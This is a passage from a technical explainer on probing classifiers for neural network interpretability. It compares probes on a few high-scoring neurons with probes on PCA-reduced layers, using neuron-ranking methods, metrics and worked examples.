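# Probing a neural network with a few high-scoring neurons instead of a reduced layer

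## Probing classifiers, neurons and layers

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict a labelled property of the network's input, without changing the network itself. Suppose the property is whether a sentence is in French. An experimenter labels a few thousand sentences, runs them through a language model and records the activations of one layer, which are typically several thousand numbers for each word or piece of a word (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*). The classifier could take as input the whole layer, a few dozen weighted sums that are each computed from the whole layer, or only the activations of ten individual neurons, chosen because they differ most between French and other text. The question in probing with a few neurons is whether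 those ten activations can replace the whole layer or its weighted sums.

The choice between probing a subset of neurons and probing a reduced layer dates back to the paper that gave probes their name, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In it, Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. The first layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, have a few million activations per picture, and the weights of a single probe filled gigabytes, so they fitted some probes on a random subset of the activations. They also considered projecting the layer to fewer dimensions, but doubted that it would help because the projection matrix can take up more space than the probe. A layer of a few thousand activations poses no such storage problem. Selecting a subset and projecting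 the layer are still the two ways to shrink a probe's input, though researchers now choose the subset by some score of relevance instead of at random.

### Inside a transformer layer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. This vector is the hidden state. Researchers also call it the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the vector and does not replace it:

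new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward part of the layer) works on each token separately. It first computes a longer vector of hidden units,

a = σ(Wx + b),

where x is the token's hidden state after a normalising step, W and b are learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry by itself. A second matrix then maps a back to the width of the residual stream, and the result is the MLP's output.

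Many recent models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, use gated MLP layers, in which each hidden unit is a product, aᵢ = σ(gᵢ)·uᵢ, where gᵢ and uᵢ are different weighted sums of the layer's input x. A gated unit can therefore take large values of either sign. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each unit as two, one per sign, because the two signs correspond to nearly unrelated directions in the input. A linear probe with a single weight for such a unit puts both signs on one scale.

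### Two things called a neuron

Papers on probing differ in what they call a neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which probed seven language models for over 100 properties, uses the word for a hidden unit of the MLP. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) uses it for one of the 768 coordinates of the hidden state in M-BERT, a multilingual version of the language model BERT. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) covers both uses by applying the word to a single output dimension of any component. The word is still used loosely. For example, *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looks for neurons among BERT's hidden states across all 12 layers, with a procedure that it attributes to Gurnee and colleagues,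 whose probes took MLP units as input.

The distinction between the two kinds of neuron matters because there is good reason to expect them to behave differently. Every component that takes input from the residual stream, or adds to it, does so through a matrix. One could rotate the whole stream, apply the opposite rotation to all those matrices, and get a network that computes the same function with different coordinates. In theory, then, no single coordinate of the hidden state should mean anything in particular. Rotating the MLP's hidden units before applying σ, however, would change what the network computes, because σ acts on each unit separately. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of coordinates like these hidden units a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in such a basis.

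Rotating a layer's coordinates makes no difference to a probe that takes the whole layer as input, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way keeps its predictions the same. A probe on only ten coordinates could go from excellent to useless after the rotation, even though the network's behaviour had not changed.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 1,280 hidden-state coordinates and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them took extreme values, which should not happen if the coordinates were arbitrary. They tentatively attributed this to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, because it rescales each parameter separately. Hidden-state coordinates are therefore not wholly interchangeable, but this is a weak reason to expect a property such as grammatical number to be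 encoded in only a few of them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, offer some indirect evidence of how much the two kinds of neuron can differ. In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's choice between singular and plural verbs while every other unit stays fixed at its average value. The sets were about 100 times smaller with MLP hidden units than with the coordinates of the MLP's output, although only one matrix separates the two. The experiment concerns the model's behaviour, not a probe's accuracy, but it suggests that a result for one kind of neuron may not hold for the other.

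### Fitting a probe

The usual probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds everything up, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d·a_d + c))

Here a₁ to a_d are the activations. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant c, and the probe predicts "French" when p exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. A probe on a few neurons uses the same formula with nearly all the weights at zero. A k-sparse probe has at most k non-zero weights.

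The experimenter fits the weights on one part of the labelled data, the training set, and measures performance on a separate test set. This separation matters a great deal for wide layers, because when a layer has more activations than there are training examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is a fair example of current practice. It uses 113 yes-or-no tasks, with up to 1,024 training examples for each, a validation set for choosing settings such as the penalty on large weights, and test sets of 1,945 examples on average. In a probe on few neurons, choosing the neurons is also part of the fitting, so if the experimenter uses the test labels to rank neurons, the test score is no longer a fair measure of performance on new data.

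A layer produces one vector per token, but the label often applies to a whole sentence, so the experimenter has to pool the vectors into one. Hazenoot and colleagues describe three common ways to do this. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector, which in most current language models is the only one that can draw on the whole text, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Mean pooling averages each activation over all tokens, which dilutes a signal that appears on only a few of them. Max pooling takes each activation's highest value across the text, which preserves a brief signal but also keeps outliers. In their tests on financial sentences that annotators had labelled for environmental, social or governance content, last-token pooling worked best for the environmental label and max pooling for the social and governance labels.

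"Max pooling" has a second meaning. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the max probe computes a score for every token and then takes the highest. Pooling before or after scoring gives the same result for averages, since the mean of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the means, but not for maxima, since taking the maximum of each activation separately can produce a vector that no token ever had. Switching to another kind of pooling after fitting a probe can also hurt its performance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that directions fitted at the last token always did worse when the score was a maximum over all tokens.

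Pooling also makes it harder to tell what a selected neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron active only on French nouns and one active only on French verbs can look the same once the experimenter averages their activations over the sentence.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

Suppose a test set has 100 sentences, 10 of them French. A probe labels 12 sentences French, and 8 of those are. It misses 2 French sentences, raises 4 false alarms, and correctly labels the other 86 as not French.

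Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, (8 + 86)/100 = 94%. That sounds better than it is, because a probe that never predicts French would reach 90%. Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, 8/12 = 0.67. Recall is the share of the actual positives that it found, 8/10 = 0.80. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

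F1 is zero for the probe that never predicts French, which is why Gurnee and colleagues use it as their main measure. They also look separately at its two parts, precision and recall. High recall with low precision suggests that the selected neurons also respond to other things, or to something broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that they respond to something narrower, such as French nouns only.

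AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. The test set above has 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one French and one non-French sentence. If the French sentence scores higher in 870 of them, the AUC is 0.97. A probe that scores sentences at random has an expected AUC of 0.5.

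Accuracy and F1 can move in opposite directions when the classification threshold changes. One of Hazenoot and colleagues' governance classifiers scored sentences along a single direction in the activations. With a threshold chosen on validation data, its accuracy was 0.770 and its F1 was 0.531. With the threshold that maximised accuracy on the test set, accuracy rose to 0.808 and F1 fell to 0.422. The AUC was 0.811 in both cases because the scores were the same.

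A claim that a small probe "keeps 95% of the performance" means little unless the reader knows the measure and its chance level. For example, a fall in AUC from 0.98 to 0.74 is a loss of about a quarter when measured from zero, but a loss of half when measured from the chance level of 0.5.

### Selecting and projecting

Selecting neurons and compressing a layer both produce a short list of numbers, but those numbers can depend on different activations. Suppose a layer has four activations, (3, 0, 2, 1). Selecting the first and third gives the probe (3, 2). Projecting the layer onto two directions, with weights (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½), also gives it (3, 2). Changing only the second or fourth activation would alter both projected values but neither selected value.

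A direction is a list of weights, one for every neuron in the layer, and projecting onto it means taking the weighted sum of the activations. Selecting a neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Principal component analysis (PCA), a common way to find directions, normally gives some weight to every neuron. A linear probe on a projection computes a weighted sum of weighted sums, so it amounts to one set of weights over the entire layer. The experimenter has fewer numbers to fit, but running the probe still requires every activation. On their 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues tried probing the whole layer, its principal components, and a selection of 16 or 128 units. However, they selected these units from a sparse autoencoder instead of from the model's own neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to re-express the layer through many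 rarely active units.

One neuron may not be enough to detect a property, because neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons that it shares with other features. In such a network, no single neuron cleanly indicates any one feature, so a probe needs several neurons to tell the features apart.

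### Prediction, location and use

Suppose a probe on ten neurons reaches an AUC of 0.95 for French. One might want to draw three conclusions from this result, and each needs its own evidence.

**Can the property be predicted from these neurons?** The test score measures this directly, and it may be all that matters to someone who only wants a detector that takes little compute. But a high score doesn't show that the network has learned the property. Alain and Bengio put probes on a network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were still random. Test error fell from 8% on the raw image to 2% on the later layers.

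**Is the property located in the selected neurons?** Antverg and Belinkov distinguish information held by a small set of neurons from information dispersed over the layer. A high score for ten neurons doesn't show which kind it is, because another ten might score as well. The selected neurons may not even respond most strongly to the property. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that neurons detected them with a mean AUC of 0.988, but the text on which each selected neuron was most active almost never contained the phrase. For the units of a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the MLP, that text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. The neurons were evidently somewhat more active on the phrase than on most other text, which is enough for a high AUC, but even more active on something else.

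A probe reveals little about whether the network uses its high-scoring neurons, because the experimenter trains the probe separately, after the network has finished learning. The probe finds a correlation between activations and a property, but the network's own predictions need not depend on that property. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identifies this as the main limitation of the method. He cites experiments in which researchers trained networks on data where the property never varied, so it could not help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict it. Finding out whether a neuron matters requires an intervention, in which researchers change its activation, run the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes. Antverg and Belinkov did this for the neurons that several methods ranked highest. They found that the information a probe could find in those neurons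 overlapped with, but was not the same as, the information the model used.

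## How neurons are scored and selected

Choosing ten neurons out of a layer is a search problem with far too many candidate answers to try them all. A layer with d neurons has d!/(k!(d − k)!) subsets of size k, which for d = 768 and k = 10 is about 2 × 10²². Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, write the goal as

C* = argmax over |C| ≤ k of Σₙ log p(yₙ | aₙ,C)

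Here C is a set of neurons, aₙ,C is the list of their activations on the n-th held-out example, and p is the probability that a probe on those neurons assigns to the correct label yₙ. Accuracy or another measure could replace the log-probability. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is both exact and reasonably fast on every case.

Most methods therefore rank the neurons by some score and give the probe the top k. This takes much less computation, but it assumes that the best pair contains the best single neuron, the best trio contains the best pair, and so on. That is often roughly true, but it can fail, as an example below shows.

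All the supervised scores in use compare positive examples with negative ones, so the ranking depends on which negatives are chosen. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians' names. If the negatives are random tokens, neurons that respond to any person's name will score well, because few random tokens concern people. Using other people's names as negatives removes those neurons from the top of the ranking, but neurons that respond to political content in general may still score well.

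### Scoring neurons one at a time

The simplest score is the mean difference,

sⱼ = |average of aⱼ on positives − average of aⱼ on negatives|

A neuron that averages 2.1 on French sentences and 0.3 on the rest scores 1.8. Antverg and Belinkov call this method Probeless, because it ranks neurons without training a classifier. For properties with more than two labels they add up the differences between all pairs of labels:

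rⱼ = Σ over z, z′ of |qⱼ(z) − qⱼ(z′)|

where qⱼ(z) is neuron j's average activation on words with label z. The sum can favour a neuron that picks out only one label. Suppose a language has singular, dual and plural nouns. A neuron with averages of 0, 0 and 6 scores 12 (counting each pair once), while a neuron with averages of 0, 2 and 4 scores only 8, although it is the only one of the two that distinguishes singular from dual.

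The absolute value in the formula also matters, though some papers omit it. Without it, a neuron that stops firing on French text would rank at the bottom, even though a linear probe can use that neuron by giving it a negative weight.

Mean differences take almost no time to compute. In Gurnee and colleagues' timings, selection by mean difference took 0.29 seconds per run, compared with 0.26 for random selection. But the score ignores how much a neuron varies within each class. A difference of 1.8 is large for a neuron that normally stays within 0.5 of its average and small for one that often moves 20 away from it. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the F-statistic, which corrects for this by dividing the variation between the classes by the variation within them, and it took 0.30 seconds per run.

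Mutual information makes no assumption about averages at all. It measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label,

I(aⱼ; y) = H(y) − H(y | aⱼ)

where H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no label with equally many examples of each kind. Suppose a neuron is close to 0 on every negative example and close to either +3 or −3 on positive ones, equally often. Its mean difference is zero, but its mutual information is a full bit. Whether that helps depends on the probe. A linear probe on this neuron alone has one weight and one threshold, so it cannot separate the middle of the range from both ends, and a high score would waste one of the k places. Estimating mutual information for a continuous activation is also slow. The nearest-neighbour method that Gurnee and colleagues used took 32 seconds per run.

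Other single-neuron scores are similar. One is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the tokens on which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold with the tokens that have the property. It divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. Another score treats the activation as a classifier's output and computes its average precision. Sajjad and colleagues point out that single-neuron scores cannot identify groups of neurons that are informative only together.

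### A pair of neurons that single-neuron scores miss

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Neuron A has activation y + n, where n is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Neuron B has activation n, the same noise without the label. Neuron C has activation 0.8y + m, where m is separate noise, also with variance 1.

| Neuron | Activation | Mean difference | Accuracy alone | Weight in a lightly penalised probe on all three |
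|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | y + n | 2.0 | 84% | large, positive |
| B | n | 0 | 50% | equally large, negative |
| C | 0.8y + m | 1.6 | 79% | close to zero |

Every method that scores neurons individually ranks A first, C second and B last. A probe on A and C reaches 90%, since two noisy readings of the label are better than one. But a probe on A and B reaches 100%, even though B alone contains no information about the label, because subtracting B removes A's noise: A − B = (y + n) − n = y.

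Two neurons in a real network are unlikely to share exactly the same noise, but B can be a better partner for A than C is even if the noise in A and B is only partly correlated. If that correlation is ρ, the best accuracy from A and B is Φ(1/√(1 − ρ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At ρ = 0.5 they reach 88%, slightly less than A and C. B becomes the better partner above about ρ = 0.62, and at ρ = 0.9 A and B reach 99%.

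The general rule behind this is a standard result. When both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear probe has weights proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ is the vector of mean differences, with their signs. Ranking by mean difference looks only at δ. Ranking by the weights of a well-fitted probe looks at Σ⁻¹δ, which also depends on how the neurons vary together. The two rankings are the same if the neurons are uncorrelated within each class and equally variable, and they can be very different otherwise.

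A neuron can therefore be useful to a probe despite a low mean difference, and it can receive a large weight without carrying the property. A and B make the most accurate two-neuron detector, but B's weight would mislead someone trying to find where the network encodes y.

### Ranking by the weights of a probe

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked neurons by the weights of a probe. They studied a translation system and a language model built from LSTMs, a recurrent architecture older than the transformer, and their neurons were coordinates of the hidden state. They trained a logistic regression on the whole vector by minimising

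L(w) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | aᵢ) + λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first term measures how badly the probe predicts the labels. The other two penalise large weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly. The λ₁ term alone is an L1 penalty, or lasso. It pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is, so many weights end at exactly zero. The λ₂ term alone is an L2 penalty, or ridge. Its push weakens as a weight shrinks, so weights get small but rarely reach zero. Dalvi and colleagues used both, a combination called the elastic net, because they expected some properties to depend on single neurons and others on groups of correlated ones.

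For one label, the ranking sorts neurons by the absolute value of their weights. For a task with many labels, such as parts of speech, Dalvi and colleagues merged the rankings. For each label, they selected the top neurons that together account for a small percentage of that label's total absolute weight. If a label's weights are 5, 3, 1 and 1, the first neuron covers 50% of the total and the first two cover 80%. They pooled the selected neurons across labels, then kept raising the percentage and adding new neurons until they reached 100%. Antverg and Belinkov noticed that this gives each label the same number of places at every stage. If ten neurons matter for one label and only two for another, each label gets five of the first ten places, so three unimportant neurons rank ahead of five important ones. Antverg and Belinkov instead sorted neurons by their average absolute weight across labels,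 which worked better in their early experiments.

The ranking depends heavily on the penalties, which papers often mention only in passing. In the A, B, C example, a probe with a light penalty finds A − B, so A and B get the two largest weights. With a very heavy L2 penalty, all weights stay near zero, where the loss gradient for each weight is proportional to that neuron's mean difference (assuming equally many positives and negatives). The weights then come out in the ratio 2 : 0 : 1.6, so the top two are A and C. A heavy L1 penalty behaves similarly at first, because as it is loosened, the neuron with the largest mean difference is the first to get a non-zero weight.

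Dalvi and colleagues chose their penalties by hand from a grid, setting both to 10⁻⁵. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, found this cumbersome and error-prone, and automated it. For each pair of penalties they computed

S = ½(A_top − A_bottom) − ½(A_free − A_pen)

A_top is the trained probe's accuracy when all but the top 20% of neurons are set to zero, and A_bottom is the same for the bottom 20%. A_free is the accuracy of a probe on all neurons with no penalty, and A_pen is its accuracy with the penalties being tested. A good setting separates the top of the ranking from the bottom without losing much overall accuracy. The criterion is sensible but somewhat circular, because it tests the ranking with the same probe that produced it.

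Training a probe on the full layer takes longer than computing averages but is still fast. With an L1 penalty, it took Gurnee and colleagues about 8 seconds per run. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues doubted that a probe's weights are a robust criterion for selecting neurons, because the weights are sensitive to correlations between neurons, the neurons' variance and the penalty.

### Scale and correlated neurons

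Multiplying one neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights in the network by 10 doesn't change what the network computes. But it makes the neuron's mean difference ten times larger and its weight in an unpenalised probe ten times smaller. The neuron would therefore move up a ranking by mean difference and down a ranking by probe weight, for reasons unrelated to the property.

With penalties there is a further problem, because a neuron with small activations needs a large weight to have any effect, and large weights are what the penalty discourages. The usual remedy for all of this is to standardise each neuron before ranking,

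zⱼ = (aⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ

where mⱼ and sⱼ are its average and standard deviation on the training set. Sajjad and colleagues recommend this step for any method that probes neurons, since variance differs strikingly between layers. It matters most when neurons from several layers compete in one list, as in Durrani and colleagues' work, which ranked 9,984 hidden-state coordinates from the 13 layers of BERT (the embedding layer and 12 transformer layers) together. Within a single layer of the residual stream, the few coordinates that take extreme values could also dominate a ranking by raw mean difference. Mutual information and the F-statistic do not have this problem, since rescaling a neuron leaves both unchanged.

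Standardising does not correct for correlated neurons, and each method mishandles them differently. In the extreme case where two identical neurons both track the property well, mean difference gives them the same high score and selects both, although the second adds no information.

When two neurons are copies of each other, an L2 penalty splits the weight between them, because two weights of 0.5 give a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while a single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1. Each copy then looks half as important as the neuron would alone, and a weaker neuron with a weight of 0.6 ranks above both. With ten copies, each would have a weight of 0.1, and the most informative signal in the layer could drop out of the top of the ranking.

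An L1 penalty is the same however the probe divides weight between two neurons that are copies of each other. When the copies are not quite identical, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and small changes in the data can decide which one stays. This leaves room for other neurons in a short list, which suits someone who only wants a small detector. It is less suitable for finding all the neurons that track the property, which is why Dalvi and colleagues added the L2 term.

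### Greedy search with a Gaussian classifier

A greedy search avoids some of these problems by scoring neurons in combination. It first tests each neuron alone and keeps the best, then tests each remaining neuron together with that one and keeps the best pair, and so on. In the A, B, C example, it would choose A first and then B, because it tests B alongside A.

Greedily choosing k of d neurons requires training d + (d − 1) + … + (d − k + 1) probes. For a single property in a single layer of BERT, that is about 37,000 probes to choose the first 50 of 768 neurons and about 295,000 to rank them all, which is impractical. Antverg and Belinkov say a complete greedy ranking with a linear probe takes d! trainings, but that is the number of possible orderings.

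Torroba Hennigen and colleagues got around this with a probe that needs training only once. For each label v they fit a multivariate Gaussian to the activations of the whole layer, with a vector of averages μᵥ and a covariance matrix Σᵥ. A Gaussian has the convenient property that its restriction to some of the coordinates is again a Gaussian, whose parameters are the matching entries of μᵥ and the matching rows and columns of Σᵥ. A probe for any subset C then follows from Bayes' rule:

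p(v | a_C) = p(v) N(a_C; μᵥ,C, Σᵥ,C) / Σ over v′ of p(v′) N(a_C; μᵥ′,C, Σᵥ′,C)

where N is the Gaussian density and p(v) is how common the label is. The greedy search still has to evaluate tens of thousands of subsets, but it no longer has to train anything for each of them. Since every label has its own covariance matrix, the boundary between two labels can be a curve. The probe can therefore use a neuron that has the same average for both labels but varies more for one of them.

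Fitting a 768 × 768 covariance matrix takes a lot of data, and the plain estimate has no inverse when there are fewer examples than neurons. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues dealt with this by combining the data with a prior distribution over the parameters, which keeps the matrix invertible.

A larger problem is that activations are often not Gaussian. Adding a neuron to a set can never reduce the information in it, but *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports that with this probe the measured information often fell as the set grew, sometimes below zero, because each badly modelled neuron made the fitted distribution worse. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had anticipated such drops and reported, for each set, the best accuracy of any subset within it. This keeps the reported accuracy from falling as the set grows, but it doesn't change which neurons are selected. Antverg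 and Belinkov note that adding an informative neuron is unlikely to improve the probe's performance if the neuron is far from Gaussian, so the search passes it over.

*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* proposes probes that share one set of parameters across all subsets of neurons and make no such assumption. In its comparison, one of these probes selected more informative neurons than a ranking by linear-probe weights did at every set size, and it did far better than the Gaussian probe on larger sets.

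Greedy search can also miss the best pair of neurons, whichever probe it uses. If neuron C in the example were 1.2y + m, it would be the best single neuron, with 88% accuracy, and the search would take it first. B adds nothing to C, so the search would take A next and reach 94%. A and B together would still reach 100%, but the search would not have both until its third step. No ranking could give both the best single neuron and the best pair here, because the best pair does not include C.

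### Adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues proposed two further methods, both for the hidden units of the MLP, where a layer can have more than 10,000 neurons.

Adaptive thresholding starts with a large set of neurons and removes them in steps. It trains a logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty, keeps the neurons with the largest absolute weights, retrains on these alone, and repeats with a smaller number each time. A run might go from 1,024 neurons to 512, then 256, and eventually down to one, producing a probe at each size. This improves on a single ranking by weights because each round recomputes the weights for the remaining neurons. If an early round drops A, the next will no longer give B a large weight, because B has nothing left to correct. The method can still go wrong with correlated neurons, since a round may discard every neuron that carries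 a useful signal if the weight is split among them.

Optimal sparse probing attacks the subset problem directly. It looks for the weights that minimise

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·aᵢ + c)) + λ Σⱼ wⱼ², with at most k non-zero weights

The first term is the hinge loss of a support vector machine, a linear classifier. It is zero for an example far enough on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily as the example moves toward the wrong side.

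The solver uses cutting planes. It starts with a subset of k neurons and fits the best classifier on it, which is easy once the subset is fixed. The solution gives the loss for that subset and a lower bound on the loss for every other subset. The solver then moves to the subset with the lowest bound so far and fits again, which gives new bounds that rule out more candidates. When the lowest remaining bound is no lower than the best loss found, no other subset can have a lower loss, so the solver has proved its answer optimal without trying every subset.

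For large k, the search takes too long. Gurnee and colleagues stopped each search after 60 seconds. Searches often reached that limit at larger k, and the average run took 53 seconds. They also gave the solver only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference, which still leaves about 537 million ways to choose eight.

The proof of optimality applies only to the loss on the training data, at one penalty strength, and among the 50 neurons that passed the filter. Gurnee and colleagues often had to set the penalty quite high to make the solver finish. A neuron like B has a mean difference of zero, so the filter would remove it and the solver would never evaluate the pair A and B.

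The same reservation applies to their comparison of methods, since they also applied the other methods only to the top 1,024 neurons by mean difference. That is half of a layer in the smallest model they studied, but one-sixteenth of a layer in the largest. With up to eight neurons, the methods' F1 scores were all within about 0.02 of each other. This is good evidence that the choice of method matters little among neurons with a high mean difference, but much weaker evidence about the neurons outside the top 1,024.

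In those results, L1 weights did slightly worse than mean difference for probes on one or two neurons and slightly better for probes on three or more, which fits the example above. A weight reflects what a neuron contributes alongside the others in the full probe, so it is a poor guide to how well the neuron will do alone and a better one when several of the others are kept.

### Why the probe is refitted

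After selecting k neurons with any of these methods, the experimenter normally trains a new probe on those neurons alone instead of reusing the weights from the selection step.

Mean difference and mutual information produce scores but no weights, so a probe must be trained on the selected neurons. With a ranking by probe weights, one could keep the original weights and set all the other neurons to zero, but those weights were right only for the full set. For example, a lightly penalised probe on A, B and C gives C a weight near zero, because A − B already determines the label. Without B, that probe effectively uses A alone and is 84% accurate. Refitting on A and C raises C's weight to 0.8 times A's and accuracy to 90%.

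Durrani and colleagues' results on part-of-speech tagging with BERT show how much retraining the probe on the selected coordinates can matter. A probe on all 9,984 coordinates was 96.0% accurate. Accuracy fell to 90.2% when they kept only the top 20% of coordinates with their original weights, but a probe retrained on just the top 4% reached 95.9%. Without retraining, part-of-speech tagging would seem to need well over a fifth of the coordinates.

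They also used refitting to choose k. They started with a small set of neurons, then added 1% of the neurons at a time and retrained until accuracy was within half a percentage point of the full probe's.

Refitting also lets any classifier use any ranking, so researchers can test a ranking with a classifier other than the one that produced it, as Antverg and Belinkov did.

### How far the rankings agree

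No list of the correct neurons for a property exists to check these methods against. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, therefore compared the methods' rankings with each other, reasoning that neurons found by several methods are more likely to be informative. They tested six methods: mean difference, IoU, probe weights with L1, L2 and elastic-net penalties, and the greedy Gaussian search. For parts of speech and other grammatical and semantic categories, they used each method to find the top 10, 30 and 50 hidden-state coordinates in layers of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, which have 768 coordinates per layer.

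Only the most similar pairs of methods share over 60% of their top neurons, although the paper's summary applies that figure to the methods in general. For parts of speech in BERT, the overlap reached 66% between mean difference and elastic-net weights and 64% between elastic-net and L1 weights. Mean difference and L1 weights shared 55%. L2 weights never shared more than 29% with any other method, mean difference and IoU shared at most 30%, and the Gaussian search shared few neurons with any other method. Random selections overlapped with the others by less than 3%, so even the methods with low overlap were not selecting neurons at random.

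The top neurons from mean difference overlapped most with those from the other methods, and this agreement fell least in the last layer. On a score that compares each method's list with a combined ranking from the other methods, elastic-net weights fell from 0.54 in BERT's layer 6 to 0.39 in layer 12, while mean difference fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger correlations between neurons in the last layer, which is plausible because such correlations affect probe weights.

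Antverg and Belinkov found a similar pattern in M-BERT. Among the top 100 of 768 neurons, the selections made by mean difference and linear-probe weights usually overlapped most with each other and less with those of the Gaussian search. When neurons were ranked by mean difference, the top 100 for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common in one layer, compared with 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian search rarely showed such consistency across languages, which Antverg and Belinkov consider a possible weakness.

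It may be unwise to read too much into the agreement, since methods can agree because they miss the same things.

In the A, B, C example, mean difference, mutual information and the F-statistic all choose A and C and miss the better pair. Fan and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that several similar methods can outvote a different one that is right. Three of their six methods are versions of the same penalised regression. The overlap between mean difference and L1 weights is also partly expected, because a strong L1 penalty admits neurons with large mean differences first.

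Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for comparing many values of k, and optimal sparse probing only when someone needs a formal guarantee and has the computing time. They also suggest using a fast score to find promising neurons and layers, then a slower method to refine the choice. Recent benchmarks mostly use mean difference followed by logistic regression, while papers that try to locate the neurons behind a particular behaviour tend to use an L1 penalty.

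## Reducing a layer to a few directions

Reducing a layer combines the activations of all its neurons into a few weighted sums, whereas selecting neurons discards most of the layer. The experimenter can compute the weights from the activations alone, as in principal component analysis (PCA), compute them from the activations and the labels together, or choose them at random.

### Principal component analysis

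PCA finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Given the activation vectors a of n training examples, it takes four steps.

1. Centre the data by subtracting each neuron's average: x = a − μ.
2. Compute the covariance matrix S = (1/n) Σ x xᵀ. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance, and the entry for neurons i and j measures how much they rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of S, which are the directions v of length 1 for which Sv = λv. The number λ is the variance of the activations along v, and the eigenvectors are all at right angles to each other.
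4. Sort the eigenvectors by λ and keep the first m.

Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1. The eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with λ = 3, and (0.71, −0.71), with λ = 1. Keeping only the first replaces the two neurons with a multiple of their sum and retains three-quarters of the total variance.

The kept eigenvectors turn each activation vector into m numbers, called its components, and a logistic regression takes these as input in place of the activations:

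tⱼ = vⱼ·(a − μ)

Only the regression's weights, u₁ to u_m, and its constant depend on the labels. With 20 components from a layer of 4,096 neurons, that makes 21 numbers to fit. But the probe's weight on neuron i is wᵢ = Σⱼ uⱼvᵢⱼ, where vᵢⱼ is neuron i's entry in vⱼ. This weight is almost never exactly zero, so the probe still has 4,096 non-zero weights.

Components differ in scale, so a penalty on large weights favours the high-variance ones, which need only a small weight to change the prediction. Whitening removes this effect by dividing each component by its standard deviation, √λ.

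PCA ignores the labels, so the first 20 components are the same whether the probe is for French, verb tense or politicians' names. They preserve as much variance as any 20 directions can, but a high-variance direction may be unrelated to the property being probed.

### Two opposite cases

As in the earlier example, let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose a layer has only two neurons. One is y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the other is pure noise with a standard deviation of 10. They are uncorrelated and their variances are 2 and 100, so the first principal component is the pure-noise neuron. A probe on that component is right half the time, while a probe on the other neuron is right 84% of the time.

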